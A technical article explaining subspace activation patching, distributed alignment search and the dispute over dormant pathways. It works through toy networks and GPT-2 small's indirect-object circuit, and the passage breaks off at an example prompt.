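# Subspace activation patching and dormant pathways

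## Activation patching and the search for a subspace

Subspace activation patching is a technique for locating information inside a neural network. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the component of its internal values (activations) along one or a few directions with the matching component from a run on another input, and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a trained network carries out, and researchers apply it mostly to language models.

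Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that patching a subspace can change the output as predicted even when the network itself does not keep the information there. The patch may work through a dormant pathway, a route to the output that ordinary inputs leave inactive and that the patch switches on. The objection applied most to distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds subspaces automatically. Its developers, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the phenomena are real but are ordinary facts about how networks represent things, not illusions. Following the dispute requires some knowledge of transformers and patching, and a little linear algebra.

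### A prompt inside a transformer

A competent language model completes the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each token position, every layer adds its output to a running sum, called the residual stream, and every later layer takes its input from that sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next, so "Paris" should have the highest logit here.

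Each layer has two stages. In the first, several attention heads move information between positions. The last token of the prompt is "in", which has nothing to do with Paris, so some head has to bring information about the tower forward from an earlier position. The second stage is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out its three steps:

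1. An input matrix, W_in, turns the residual stream vector into a longer vector.
2. A nonlinear function acts on each number of that longer vector separately. The results are the activations of the layer's neurons.
3. An output matrix, W_out, turns the neuron activations back into a vector of the residual stream's size, and the layer adds this vector to the stream.

Much of the later evidence comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI. Its residual stream has 768 numbers at each position, and the MLP's hidden layer has 3,072, a typical ratio of four. "Activation" can refer to any of these intermediate values, whether the output of a head, the hidden layer of an MLP, or the residual stream.

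### Patching a whole component

Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, tests whether a component matters for a model's output by replacing its activation with one saved from a run on a different prompt. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", the source prompt, and saves the activation of one component, such as the hidden layer of one MLP. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", the base prompt, which the model would normally complete with "Rome". During this run, the researcher replaces the component's activation with the saved one, and the later layers compute from the replacement. If the model now answers "Paris", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is. The effect is usually partial, with the logits falling somewhere between those of the two normal runs. Repeating the procedure for every component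 shows where the relevant information is.

Activation patching can detect only the parts of a model that respond to differences between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that patching from a source prompt in Italian would locate the parts that register the language. Patching between two prompts about the Colosseum, one asking for its city and the other for its country, would locate the parts that select which attribute to recall. A positive result therefore applies only to one contrast, on one family of prompts.

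Even then, a patching result needs careful interpretation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps: an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination. In a run on random words, patching in the neuron's activation alone is enough to bring back "Prize", because the saved value already contains the head's contribution. Patching in the head's output alone does not bring it back. The experiment shows that the neuron's value is sufficient, but not that the neuron performs the whole computation. Negative results can also mislead, because some models have backup heads that take over when a patch or a deletion disrupts the usual ones.

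### From components to directions

Patching a whole component overwrites everything its activation encodes. The activation that distinguishes the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum may also encode that the sentence is in English and about a building. Individual neurons are a finer unit to patch but often a poor one, because a neuron commonly responds to several unrelated things and concepts are commonly spread over many neurons.

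Researchers therefore turned to directions in activation space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent features of their input as such directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) traces the hypothesis's prominence to a 2013 finding that the difference between the word vectors for "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between those for "man" and "woman", as if one direction stood for gender. The strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, is false, since GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is only that some features are directions, and the survey lists many that fit, including sentiment, truthfulness and the latitude of places.

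The definition of the feature also matters. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers reading the internal activations could tell black pieces from white ones only 62 to 75% of the time. When researchers instead trained the classifiers to distinguish "my piece" from "your piece", accuracy rose to 99%. Lee and colleagues note that researchers often assume linearity to justify their tools. Subspace patching is one of the tools that depend on this assumption.

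The patch itself is a small piece of arithmetic. Let act_A and act_B be the activations of the same component on source A and base B, and let v be a direction, written as a vector of length 1. The projection of each activation on v, meaning how far it extends in that direction, is the dot product p_A = v·act_A or p_B = v·act_B. Patching from A into B along v gives

act_B(patched) = act_B + (p_A − p_B)v

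so the base activation takes on the source's value along v and keeps its own value in every perpendicular direction.

In a two-neuron example, let v = (0.6, 0.8), the source activation be (5, 5) and the base activation be (−2, 4). The projections on v are p_A = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 and p_B = 0.6 × (−2) + 0.8 × 4 = 2. The difference is 5, so the patch adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) to the base, giving (1, 8). This vector has the source's projection on v, 7, and the base's projection on the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6), 4. But the second neuron's activation is now 8, higher than in the source run (5) or the base run (4). Patching can therefore combine two ordinary activations into a vector that neither input produced and that perhaps no input would.

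For a subspace of several dimensions, let the columns of a matrix V be perpendicular unit vectors that span it. The product VVᵀ then projects any activation onto the subspace, and the formula becomes

act_B(patched) = (I − VVᵀ)act_B + VVᵀact_A

where I is the identity matrix. The first term is what remains of the base, the second what comes from the source. Patching a single neuron is the special case in which v has a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere, and patching a whole component is the case in which the subspace is the entire space.

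### Distributed alignment search

A space of 3,072 dimensions has too many directions to try them all, so DAS finds one through training. The method comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability generally. The theory defines when a simple algorithm counts as a faithful simplification of a complicated network. Roughly, changing a variable in the algorithm and making the corresponding change inside the network must always lead to corresponding results. Giving the same answers as the network on normal inputs is not enough, since many different algorithms can do that.

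Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, turned this test into a search:

1. Write down a high-level causal model, meaning a simple algorithm for the task, and choose one of its intermediate variables. Choose also a place in the network and a number of dimensions, k.
2. Set up a rotation matrix R, which re-expresses the activation at that place along new axes. The first k axes are the candidate subspace.
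3. Draw a base and a source. Work out what the algorithm would answer on the base if the chosen variable had the value it has on the source. This answer is the target.
4. Run the network on both inputs, rotate both activations, copy the first k coordinates from source to base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
5. Measure how far the network's output is from the target, and adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the gap. The network's own weights stay frozen. Repeat from step 3 with new pairs.
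6. Test the finished subspace on pairs that played no part in the training.

The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of tested patches after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

One of the paper's examples, a tiny network that computes logical AND, shows why the rotation matters. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and rotates the pair by 20 degrees to get two hidden values, h₁ and h₂. The output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, and a positive number means "true". On (0, 1) the hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94, and on (1, 1) they are 0.60 and 1.28. Suppose the hypothesis is that the hidden layer stores the first input separately from the second. Then copying the first input's value from (1, 1) into (0, 1) should change the answer to "true". Copying the neuron h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still "false", so neuron-by-neuron patching would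 reject the hypothesis even though it is correct. Patching along the direction (0.94, 0.34) gives hidden values of 0.60 and 1.28 and an output of 0.08, which is "true", as the hypothesis predicts.

The same thing happened in a trained network. Geiger and colleagues used a task from developmental psychology called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. A three-layer network learned the task perfectly, and the question was whether it computed those two intermediate results.

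| Method, applied to the first layer | Best IIA for "both equality relations" |
|---|---|
| DAS | 1.00 |
| Neuron-aligned version of the DAS solution | 0.73 |
| Brute-force search over groups of neurons | 0.60 |

With 16 neurons in the layer and 8 dimensions for each relation, DAS found a perfect match. A researcher restricted to groups of neurons would have concluded that the network probably does something else. DAS does not find a match for every hypothesis, however. When Geiger and colleagues tried a rival algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, it reached only about 0.52 in that layer, hardly better than guessing. These scores are for training pairs, but the experiment used 640,000 of them, too many for a 16-by-16 rotation matrix to memorise.

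The same paper also tested DAS on networks with random, untrained weights, which perform at chance and so contain no mechanism for equality. DAS could not raise IIA in small random networks, but IIA went up as the hidden layer grew to orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. Geiger and colleagues took the experiment as a check that DAS cannot build new behaviour out of random structure. It also means that in a large enough space, the search can raise IIA even when there is no mechanism to find.

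The other involves BERT, an earlier language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. DAS found a subspace with 100% IIA for the variable "the first word entails the second", as "dog" entails "mammal". A second search inside that subspace then split it almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. The subspace that had seemed to represent entailment was therefore made up of separate representations of the two words. In the equality network the corresponding split failed, with an IIA of about 0.5, so the case that its subspace represents an abstract relation is much stronger. A perfect IIA can thus leave open what a subspace represents, and this problem is separate from that of dormant pathways.

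DAS still required someone to choose k, the size of the subspace, by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns k along with the rotation. This made the method practical for Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters. The task was to say whether a price lies between two bounds. Algorithms that check the price against one or both bounds reached an IIA of about 0.85, equal to the model's accuracy on the task, while two rival algorithms peaked at around 0.72. Random rotations already score 0.5 to 0.6, so the margin is narrower than the raw figures suggest. The rotation matrix has 16.8 million entries, enough that the alignment needs to be tested on fresh inputs. Wu and colleagues reported that it held when they changed the inputs and the instructions.

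*The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026), a study of how language models handle figurative speech, follows a now common procedure. It uses full patching to find the token position that matters, then DAS to find a small subspace there. Sometimes the search finds almost nothing. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carried digit in four-digit arithmetic problems. On held-out problems, the best subspaces produced the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another.

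### What an MLP's output matrix discards

The problem Makelov and colleagues identified arises most easily in the hidden layer of an MLP because of the shape of W_out. For example, a toy layer with three neurons could feed a residual stream of two numbers through a W_out with rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). The first output is the sum of neurons 1 and 3, and the second is neuron 2. Hidden activations of (3, 1, 2) give the output (5, 1). Raising neuron 1 by 4 and lowering neuron 3 by 4 changes the hidden activations greatly, to (7, 1, −2), but the output is still (5, 1).

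The direction (1, 0, −1) spans the null space of this matrix, so movement along it doesn't change the output. The perpendicular directions, which are all combinations of (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), form the row space, and movement along any of them changes the output. Every direction is the sum of a null-space part and a row-space part. For neuron 1 alone, the direction (1, 0, 0), these parts are (0.5, 0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0, 0.5), and only the second affects the layer's output.

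Hidden activations influence the rest of the model only through W_out, so patching along a direction v that lies entirely in the null space achieves nothing:

W_out act_B(patched) = W_out act_B + (p_A − p_B)W_out v = W_out act_B

because W_out v is zero. And the null space is large. In GPT-2 small, W_out maps 3,072 numbers to 768, which leaves a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the whole. Nothing keeps these dimensions quiet on ordinary inputs. An activation can vary along them in perfect step with some feature of the prompt, the landmark for instance, while none of that variation ever leaves the layer.

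### From a successful patch to a claim about the model

Makelov and colleagues argue that for patching to locate a feature reliably, a patch should work if and only if the subspace faithfully represents that feature in the model's own computation. If the model does use v for the feature, overwriting the component along v will usually have the expected effect, backup mechanisms aside. The converse is less certain. A patch along v can succeed only if the activation's component along v differs between source and base, and changes along v can affect the output. These two properties can come from different parts of v. A causally disconnected part, such as one in the null space, can supply the difference between source and base, while a dormant part that hardly varies on natural inputs supplies the effect on the output. DAS training doesn't rule out such directions, because it rewards the right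 output after the patch and ignores how the model produces its output without one.

Researchers still disagree about how much a high IIA shows. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) states, "High IIA means the causal hypothesis is faithfully implemented". *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) cites the dormant-pathway problem and does not treat successful intervention alone as proof of faithfulness. The developers of DAS make a narrow claim. Wu and colleagues write in their reply to Makelov that at 100% IIA the algorithm faithfully explains the network's behaviour "under the set of interventions we perform". This claim covers the network only while researchers are intervening on its activations. It takes a further inference to conclude, from a patch that changes the output as predicted, that the model uses the subspace when it runs undisturbed.

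## A three-unit network where patching the wrong direction works

Makelov and colleagues built a network in which a patch succeeds through a dormant pathway, and it is small enough to work through by hand. It takes in a number x, computes three hidden units h₁, h₂ and h₃, and puts out a number y:

h = x(1, 0, 1)

y = (0, 2, 1)·h = 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x

For every input x, h₁ and h₃ equal x and h₂ is 0. The output is 2h₂ + h₃, with no weight on h₁, so the network copies its input. Judging by the weights alone, x reaches the output through h₃.

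### Disconnected, dormant and signal-carrying directions

Let M(x) be a network's output on input x, and let U be a subspace of its hidden activations. Write u(x') for the part of the activation on input x' that lies in U, and M[U ← u](x) for the output on x when a researcher sets the part in U to u and leaves the rest alone. Makelov and colleagues give two definitions:

- U is causally disconnected if M[U ← u](x) = M(x) for every u in U. No value has any effect.
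- U is dormant if M[U ← u(x')](x) ≈ M(x) for almost all pairs of natural inputs x and x', but some other value of u changes the output substantially.

In the three-unit network, h₁ is disconnected because its output weight is 0. The unit h₂ is dormant. Patching it from another input replaces 0 with 0, but setting it to 3 would raise the output by 6.

They say only that the network copies the input to h₃ and then from h₃ to the output. The natural way to formalize this would be M[U ← u(x')](x) ≈ M(x'), meaning that a patch from x' makes the network answer as it would on x'. The unit h₃ meets this condition, but it is not the only direction that does.

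### Two patches with the same output

Take x' = 5 as the source and x = 1 as the base. The hidden activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). Patching along h₃, the direction (0, 0, 1), gives projections of 5 and 1, so the patch adds 4 along h₃:

(1, 0, 1) + 4(0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 5)

y = 2·0 + 5 = 5

Now patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2, halfway between the disconnected unit and the dormant one. For short, call it the diagonal direction. The projections are 5/√2 and 1/√2, which differ by 4/√2:

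(1, 0, 1) + (4/√2)(1, 1, 0)/√2 = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

y = 2·2 + 1 = 5

Both patches produce the source's answer for any pair of inputs. The diagonal patch gives hidden activations of ((x + x')/2, (x' − x)/2, x), so the output is (x' − x) + x = x'. Interchange intervention accuracy would be 100% for both directions, so the objective of distributed alignment search would not distinguish h₃ from the diagonal direction.

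The two patches reach 5 by different routes, though. After the diagonal patch, h₃ is still 1 and still contributes 1 to the output. The other 4 comes through h₂, which is 0 on every input unless it is patched. The diagonal patch therefore leaves the usual pathway unchanged and makes up the difference through the dormant one.

Patching either unit alone does not have this effect. Patching h₁ gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, and patching h₂ changes nothing. Patching h₁ and h₂ together also gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, even though the plane of h₁ and h₂ contains the diagonal direction. The larger patch has less effect because it sets h₂ to its value on the source, which is 0, and this leaves the dormant pathway inactive.

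The h₃ patch also creates a hidden state that no input produces, (1, 0, 5), since h₁ and h₃ are equal on every input. The mismatch doesn't affect the output, which doesn't depend on h₁.

### How the disconnected part drives the dormant part

The same thing happens in any layer that has a disconnected direction d and a dormant direction m, provided that source and base differ along d. Let d and m be perpendicular vectors of length 1, and mix them at an angle α:

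v = d cos α + m sin α

Let D = d·(act_A − act_B) be the difference between source and base along d. The two activations agree along m, so the difference in their projections on v comes from d alone:

p_A − p_B = D cos α

The patch adds this amount of v to the base activation:

(p_A − p_B)v = (D cos²α)d + (D cos α sin α)m

The first term has no effect on the output. The second moves the activation along m, where natural inputs do not move it, so the patch turns a difference that the network never uses into a change in the output. In the hidden layer of an MLP, W_out maps the d term to zero, and the layer adds (D cos α sin α)W_out m to the residual stream, a contribution that was absent before the patch.

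Makelov and colleagues also prove that equal weights give the strongest effect. The push along m is proportional to cos α sin α, which equals ½ sin 2α and peaks at α = 45°. A smaller angle gives too little of the dormant direction to act on the output, while a larger one picks up too little of the difference between source and base. In the three-unit network D is 4 and the output weight on h₂ is 2, so the patched output is 1 + 8 cos α sin α = 1 + 4 sin 2α:

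| Angle α | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output (source 5, base 1) | 1 | 3 | 4.46 | 5 | 1 |

This is also why the network needs an output weight of 2 on h₂. With a weight of 1, the best mixture of h₁ and h₂ would only bring the output to 3.

The proof assumes that the activations are exactly constant along m. If they vary slightly with the feature, the best angle moves slightly away from 45°. Researchers can still use the lemma to check a direction that DAS finds in a real model. If the direction works in this way, its disconnected and dormant parts should be roughly equal in length.

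The construction also extends to subspaces with more than one dimension. Adding directions along which source and base agree to the patched subspace doesn't change the result, so Makelov and colleagues expect higher-dimensional misleading subspaces wherever there are misleading directions. But if d and m each lie in the subspace, the patch fails, as it did for h₁ and h₂ together.

The direction m does not have to be dormant. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron with no outgoing weights to an ordinary language model. The neuron records the gender of the sentence's subject, with −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine. The same layer also has a direction that influences whether the next verb is singular or plural. Patching along a direction at 45 degrees to both can make the model continue "The man next to the counter" with "are" when the source is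 "The woman next to the counter", even though gender has no influence on the verb in this model.

The algebra is the same as before. Both subjects are singular, so source and base agree along the number direction, and the whole difference comes from the inert neuron. As Sutter and colleagues point out, their case differs from the three-unit network because the model uses the number direction all the time, while the direction that steers the three-unit network's output is 0 on all natural data. A search for directions that are inactive on natural inputs would therefore miss the number direction.

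### The row-space test

To detect dormant pathways in practice, Makelov and colleagues split the patched direction v into its null-space part and its row-space part, v = v_null + v_row, and patch again along v_row alone. If v carries the signal, removing v_null should not change the patch's effect. If the effect disappears, v_null was supplying the difference between source and base, and v_row is dormant. An effect that stays about the same is evidence against a dormant pathway. They also compare how widely natural activations spread along v_null and v_row.

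In the ICLR 2024 version of the paper, Makelov and colleagues extend this to real models. They hypothesize that some pretrained language models contain directions in MLP layers that, when patched, strongly shift the model towards the source's answer, and that this effect shrinks greatly without the null-space part. Atticus Geiger, one of the developers of DAS, co-authored both that version and the reply that criticizes the test.

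### The objection: the test rejects a good direction

Wu and colleagues apply the test to h₃, the direction that everyone accepts as genuine in this network. The output weights w = (0, 2, 1) form a matrix with a single row, so the row space consists of the multiples of w. Since w·w = 5, the row-space part of any direction v is

v_row = ((v·w)/5)w

For h₃, v·w is 1, which gives

v_row = (0, 0.4, 0.2)

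v_null = (0, 0, 1) − (0, 0.4, 0.2) = (0, −0.4, 0.8)

So most of the genuine direction lies in the null space. The source and base activations differ by (4, 0, 4), and the projection of this difference on v_row is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. Patching with v_row as it stands gives

(1, 0, 1) + 0.8(0, 0.4, 0.2) = (1, 0.32, 1.16)

y = 2 × 0.32 + 1.16 = 1.8

The full patch raised the output by 4, from 1 to 5. This one raises it by 0.8, or 20% as much. Wu and colleagues conclude that the test would classify h₃ as illusory, even though it is the correct answer in Makelov's own example.

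They do not run the diagonal direction through the same calculation, and the result is worth having. Here v·w = 2/√2 = 1.414, so

v_row = (1.414/5)(0, 2, 1) = (0, 0.566, 0.283)

The difference between source and base projects onto this as 4 × 0.283 = 1.131, and the patch gives

(1, 0, 1) + 1.131(0, 0.566, 0.283) = (1, 0.64, 1.32)

y = 2 × 0.64 + 1.32 = 2.6

The output rises by 1.6, which is 40% of the full effect. In this form, the test rejects the genuine direction and, worse, ranks the misleading one above it.

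### What changes when the vector has length 1

Both calculations use vectors that are too short. The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, but the row-space part of h₃ has length 0.447, and that of the diagonal direction has length 0.632. If v has length r, the formula moves the activation's projection along that direction only r² of the way from base to source. The 20% and 40% are just these squared lengths (0.447² = 0.2 and 0.632² = 0.4), so they reflect how far each incomplete patch moved the projection.

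Both papers' definitions call for the rescaling. Makelov and colleagues patch along the subspace that v_row spans, which is the same line however long the vector is, and Wu and colleagues define the patch for orthonormal vectors, which have length 1. Rescaling turns both row-space parts into the same vector:

(0, 2, 1)/√5 = (0, 0.894, 0.447)

The difference between source and base now projects to 4 × 0.447 = 1.789, so for either direction the patch gives

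(1, 0, 1) + 1.789(0, 0.894, 0.447) = (1, 1.6, 1.8)

y = 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5

Both directions necessarily keep 100% of their effect, because a network with one output has a one-dimensional row space. Any direction that isn't wholly in the null space becomes the row-space direction once its null-space part is removed. Patching along that direction sets the output, w·h, to its value on the source. The table extends the calculation to the other units and to (1, 0, 1)/√2, the direction along which natural activations vary.

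| Direction | Output after full patch | Row-space part, not rescaled | Row-space part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | 1 | has no row-space part |
| h₂ | 1 | 4.2 | 5 |
| h₃ | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Diagonal, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |
| Natural variation, (1, 0, 1)/√2 | 5 | 1.4 | 5 |

Even h₂ passes in the last column, although patching h₂ itself does nothing. The row-space test therefore cannot separate good directions from bad ones in this network. Wu and colleagues' objection, as they state it, fails because h₃ passes under a proper patch. But the diagonal direction also passes, even though it was supposed to illustrate what the test detects.

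Their reply does mention rescaling. A footnote says that Makelov's code rescales both parts to length 1, and that this makes the result for h₃ even worse. The claim rests on a formula that splits the effect of the full patch in two. With Δ for the difference between source and base, the change in output is

(Δ·v_null)(v_row·w) + (Δ·v_row)(v_row·w)

For h₃ this comes to 3.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 4. The first product is the cross term, where the difference comes from the null-space part and the effect from the row-space part. Wu and colleagues use this term to measure the illusion because it is what the patch loses when the null-space part is removed.

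The footnote is right that rescaling enlarges the cross term. The two parts have lengths 0.894 and 0.447, so the term grows from 3.2 to 3.2/(0.894 × 0.447) = 8. But the footnote is wrong about the patch, because the cross term equals the loss only when v_null and v_row add up to v, and after rescaling they don't. A loss of 8 would lower the output from 5 to −3. Patching along the rescaled row-space part actually gives 5, so the loss is zero.

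The arithmetic does not undermine the reply's more general point that a large null-space part is no evidence against a direction. Natural activations in this network lie on a line through (1, 0, 1), which Wu and colleagues call the data-induced submanifold. Earlier layers determine where that line runs, and it need not be perpendicular to the null space of later layers. Patching along the line turns (1, 0, 1) into (5, 0, 5), exactly the source activation, even though nine tenths of that direction's squared length is in the null space. A direction should be judged by whether the patch still works when its null-space part is removed.

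### Where the layer ends

The test fails here because the dormant unit, h₂, and the signal-carrying unit, h₃, are in the same layer. Removing the null-space part of the diagonal direction leaves a vector with components of 0.566 along h₂ and 0.283 along h₃, and h₃ varies with the input.

Suppose instead that h₁ and h₂ are the hidden layer of an MLP and h₃ is the residual stream that bypasses it. The numbers are the same, but the researcher now patches only inside the MLP, whose output weights are (0, 2). The null space is h₁ and the row space is h₂. The row-space part of the diagonal direction, rescaled, is h₂. Since h₂ is 0 in both the source and the base, patching it leaves the output at 1, and the test correctly detects a dormant pathway.

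The second arrangement is closer to the cases in real models, where the MLP layer sits between two components that pass information around it through the residual stream. A real MLP also has hundreds of outputs, so two directions will usually have different row-space parts even after rescaling, and the test can tell them apart. It did so in GPT-2 small, where most of the effect of one such direction disappeared. Still, the result for the diagonal direction depended on which units the researcher counted as one component, even though the weights stayed the same.

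### The same network in other coordinates

Choosing different axes for the hidden layer raises a similar difficulty. Makelov and colleagues describe the three units in a rotated basis that has the diagonal direction as its first axis:

- d₁ = (1, 1, 0)/√2
- d₂ = (−1, 1, −2)/√6
- d₃ = (−1, 1, 1)/√3

Along these axes the hidden activation on input x is x(0.71, −1.22, 0), and the output weights are (1.41, 0, 1.73). The output is still 0.71 × 1.41 × x = x, but the diagonal direction d₁ now carries the signal. The direction d₂ is disconnected because it varies with x but has an output weight of 0. The direction d₃ is dormant because it has a weight of 1.73 but is always 0. The old unit h₃ becomes (0, −0.82, 0.58), a mixture of the disconnected and dormant axes. A researcher who first saw the network in this form would consider the diagonal direction genuine and be suspicious of h₃.

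Wu and colleagues make the argument with a different rotation, one that keeps h₃ and replaces h₁ and h₂ with (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (−1, 1, 0)/√2. The output is then a sum of three contributions:

y = x − x + x

The network appears to copy its input twice and subtract one copy. Patching the first term from 1 to 5 gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5, and patching the last gives 1 − 1 + 5 = 5. On this view the diagonal patch succeeds because it changes one of two contributions that normally cancel.

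The cancellation is an instance of a general result. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that when a researcher splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole. In a linear network the sum is exact, and here it is 4 − 4 + 4 = 4. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation if the combined effect of the other parts is in the opposite direction.

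In the three-unit network, Tanyel and Ayvaz's formula for the largest effect of any single direction gives an increase of about 8.3, which takes the output from 1 to 9.3, past the source's answer of 5. The direction that produces this effect lies midway between (1, 0, 1), along which the activations vary, and (0, 2, 1), along which they affect the output. A search for the largest effect would choose it over both h₃ and the diagonal direction.

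Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels "disconnected", "dormant" and "faithful" are artificial in this example and use them only for exposition. They do not think the same is true of real models, where a rotation that made a misleading MLP direction look genuine would have to mix the MLP's activations with those of other components, such as the residual stream. They regard attention heads and MLP layers as meaningful units because earlier studies found that they do different kinds of work, and they expect explanations that mix them to be more complicated and less principled. Their case against the diagonal direction therefore depends on evidence about transformers that can't be obtained from the three-unit network.

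Wu and colleagues consider both descriptions correct and treat the network as an example of multiple causal abstractions. They don't think causal abstraction identifies a network's one true structure, though more interventions can sometimes distinguish between the candidates. For instance, patching the second unit of the original network leaves the output at 1, while patching the second axis of their rotated version gives 1 − 5 + 1 = −3. A hypothesis that specifies what every hidden variable does would therefore fit only one of the descriptions. But they expect several fully correct abstractions to remain when the network is complex and the algorithm is simple, as is usual when researchers apply DAS to a language model.

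## GPT-2 small and the order of two names

Anyone can tell where the signal goes in the three-unit network by reading its weights. This isn't possible in a trained language model, so Makelov and colleagues picked a task in GPT-2 small whose mechanism other researchers had already traced. The task depends on the order of two names. Their results first appeared in a 2023 LessWrong forum post, which Wu and colleagues cite as an earlier version of the paper's argument.

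### How the model picks the right name

The task is called indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". John, the subject of the second clause, appears twice, while Mary, the indirect object, appears once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 such prompts, and it gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two logits was 3.56. The task is still used as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it partly because the answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score.

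An algorithm for the task would find all the names, discard any that occur twice and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced something close to this in a circuit of 26 attention heads. They number heads by layer and position, both counted from zero, so head 8.10 is in layer 8 of a model whose last layer is 11. The main steps are:

1. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has occurred before and write down where.
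2. At the last token, "to", four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; the S stands for subject) look back at the second "John" and copy that information forward into the residual stream.
3. Three name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) read it. It steers their attention away from John, so they attend mostly to Mary and copy her name to the output.

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with a technique they call path patching. They replaced what one head sends to a chosen later component with what it sends on a prompt containing three unrelated names, and measured how far the logit gap fell. They also tested what each group of heads does. For example, when a name mover head attends fully to a name, it puts that name among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. Knowledge of the circuit can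 also be used to confuse the model. If a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" is added in the middle of the prompt, both names appear twice, and GPT-2 small ranks the wrong one higher 23% of the time. Adding another mention of John instead has no such effect.

The S-inhibition heads send two signals. The token signal means "avoid John", and the position signal means "avoid the second name", whatever that name is. Wang and colleagues separated them using prompts that reversed one signal but not the other. Both mattered, but the position signal mattered more. The position signal is also a good target for subspace patching because it has only two possible values when there are two names, so a single direction could represent it.

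The circuit is an incomplete account of the model. On its own it achieves 87% of the full model's logit gap, but Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the model behave differently, and found some that made them differ by almost as much as the original gap. Removing all three name mover heads lowered the gap by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Wang and colleagues also left the MLP layers mostly unexamined. The model still did the task well when they knocked out any single MLP except the first, but it failed when they knocked out all the later ones together. The evidence that the MLP in layer 8 was unimportant was therefore fairly weak before Makelov and colleagues tested it.

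### Three candidate directions

The layer-8 MLP is in an ideal place for a dormant pathway. Attention comes before the MLP within a layer, so this MLP runs after the last S-inhibition head writes the position signal and before the first name mover head reads it. The residual stream carries the signal past the MLP but is also the MLP's input, so the MLP's hidden activations can vary with the order of the names even if nothing later depends on that variation. The row-space test worked on the three-unit network in this same arrangement, with h₁ and h₂ inside the MLP and h₃ outside it.

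Makelov and colleagues trained distributed alignment search (DAS) at the last token to look for two directions, one among the MLP's 3,072 hidden activations and one in the 768 numbers of the residual stream after layer 8. The source and base contained the same two names in half of the training pairs and four different names in the other half. The objective was to make the model answer as if the base's names were in the source's order. Using more than a few hundred pairs did not change the results.

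The directions were tested on new material. Half of the 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places were used in training prompts and the other half in test prompts, and the test sentences followed a template that had not occurred in training. GPT-2 small gave the right name as its top answer on about 91% of the test prompts. The right name scored higher than the wrong one on about 99%. The difference comes from prompts where a third word scored higher than both names.

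Makelov and colleagues derived a third direction from the known circuit, without DAS. They took the difference between the name movers' attention scores for the first and second name and computed its gradient with respect to the residual stream after layer 8. This gradient is the direction in which a small change to the residual stream shifts attention most strongly from one name to the other. Averaging it over many prompts and the three heads cancels what is specific to particular names and leaves what depends on position. A gradient normally describes only the effect of small changes, but the attention scores here depend almost linearly on the residual stream, so the same direction also works for large ones.

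### What a successful patch does

In the main tests, source and base differ only in the order of the names. For example:

- Source: "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to"
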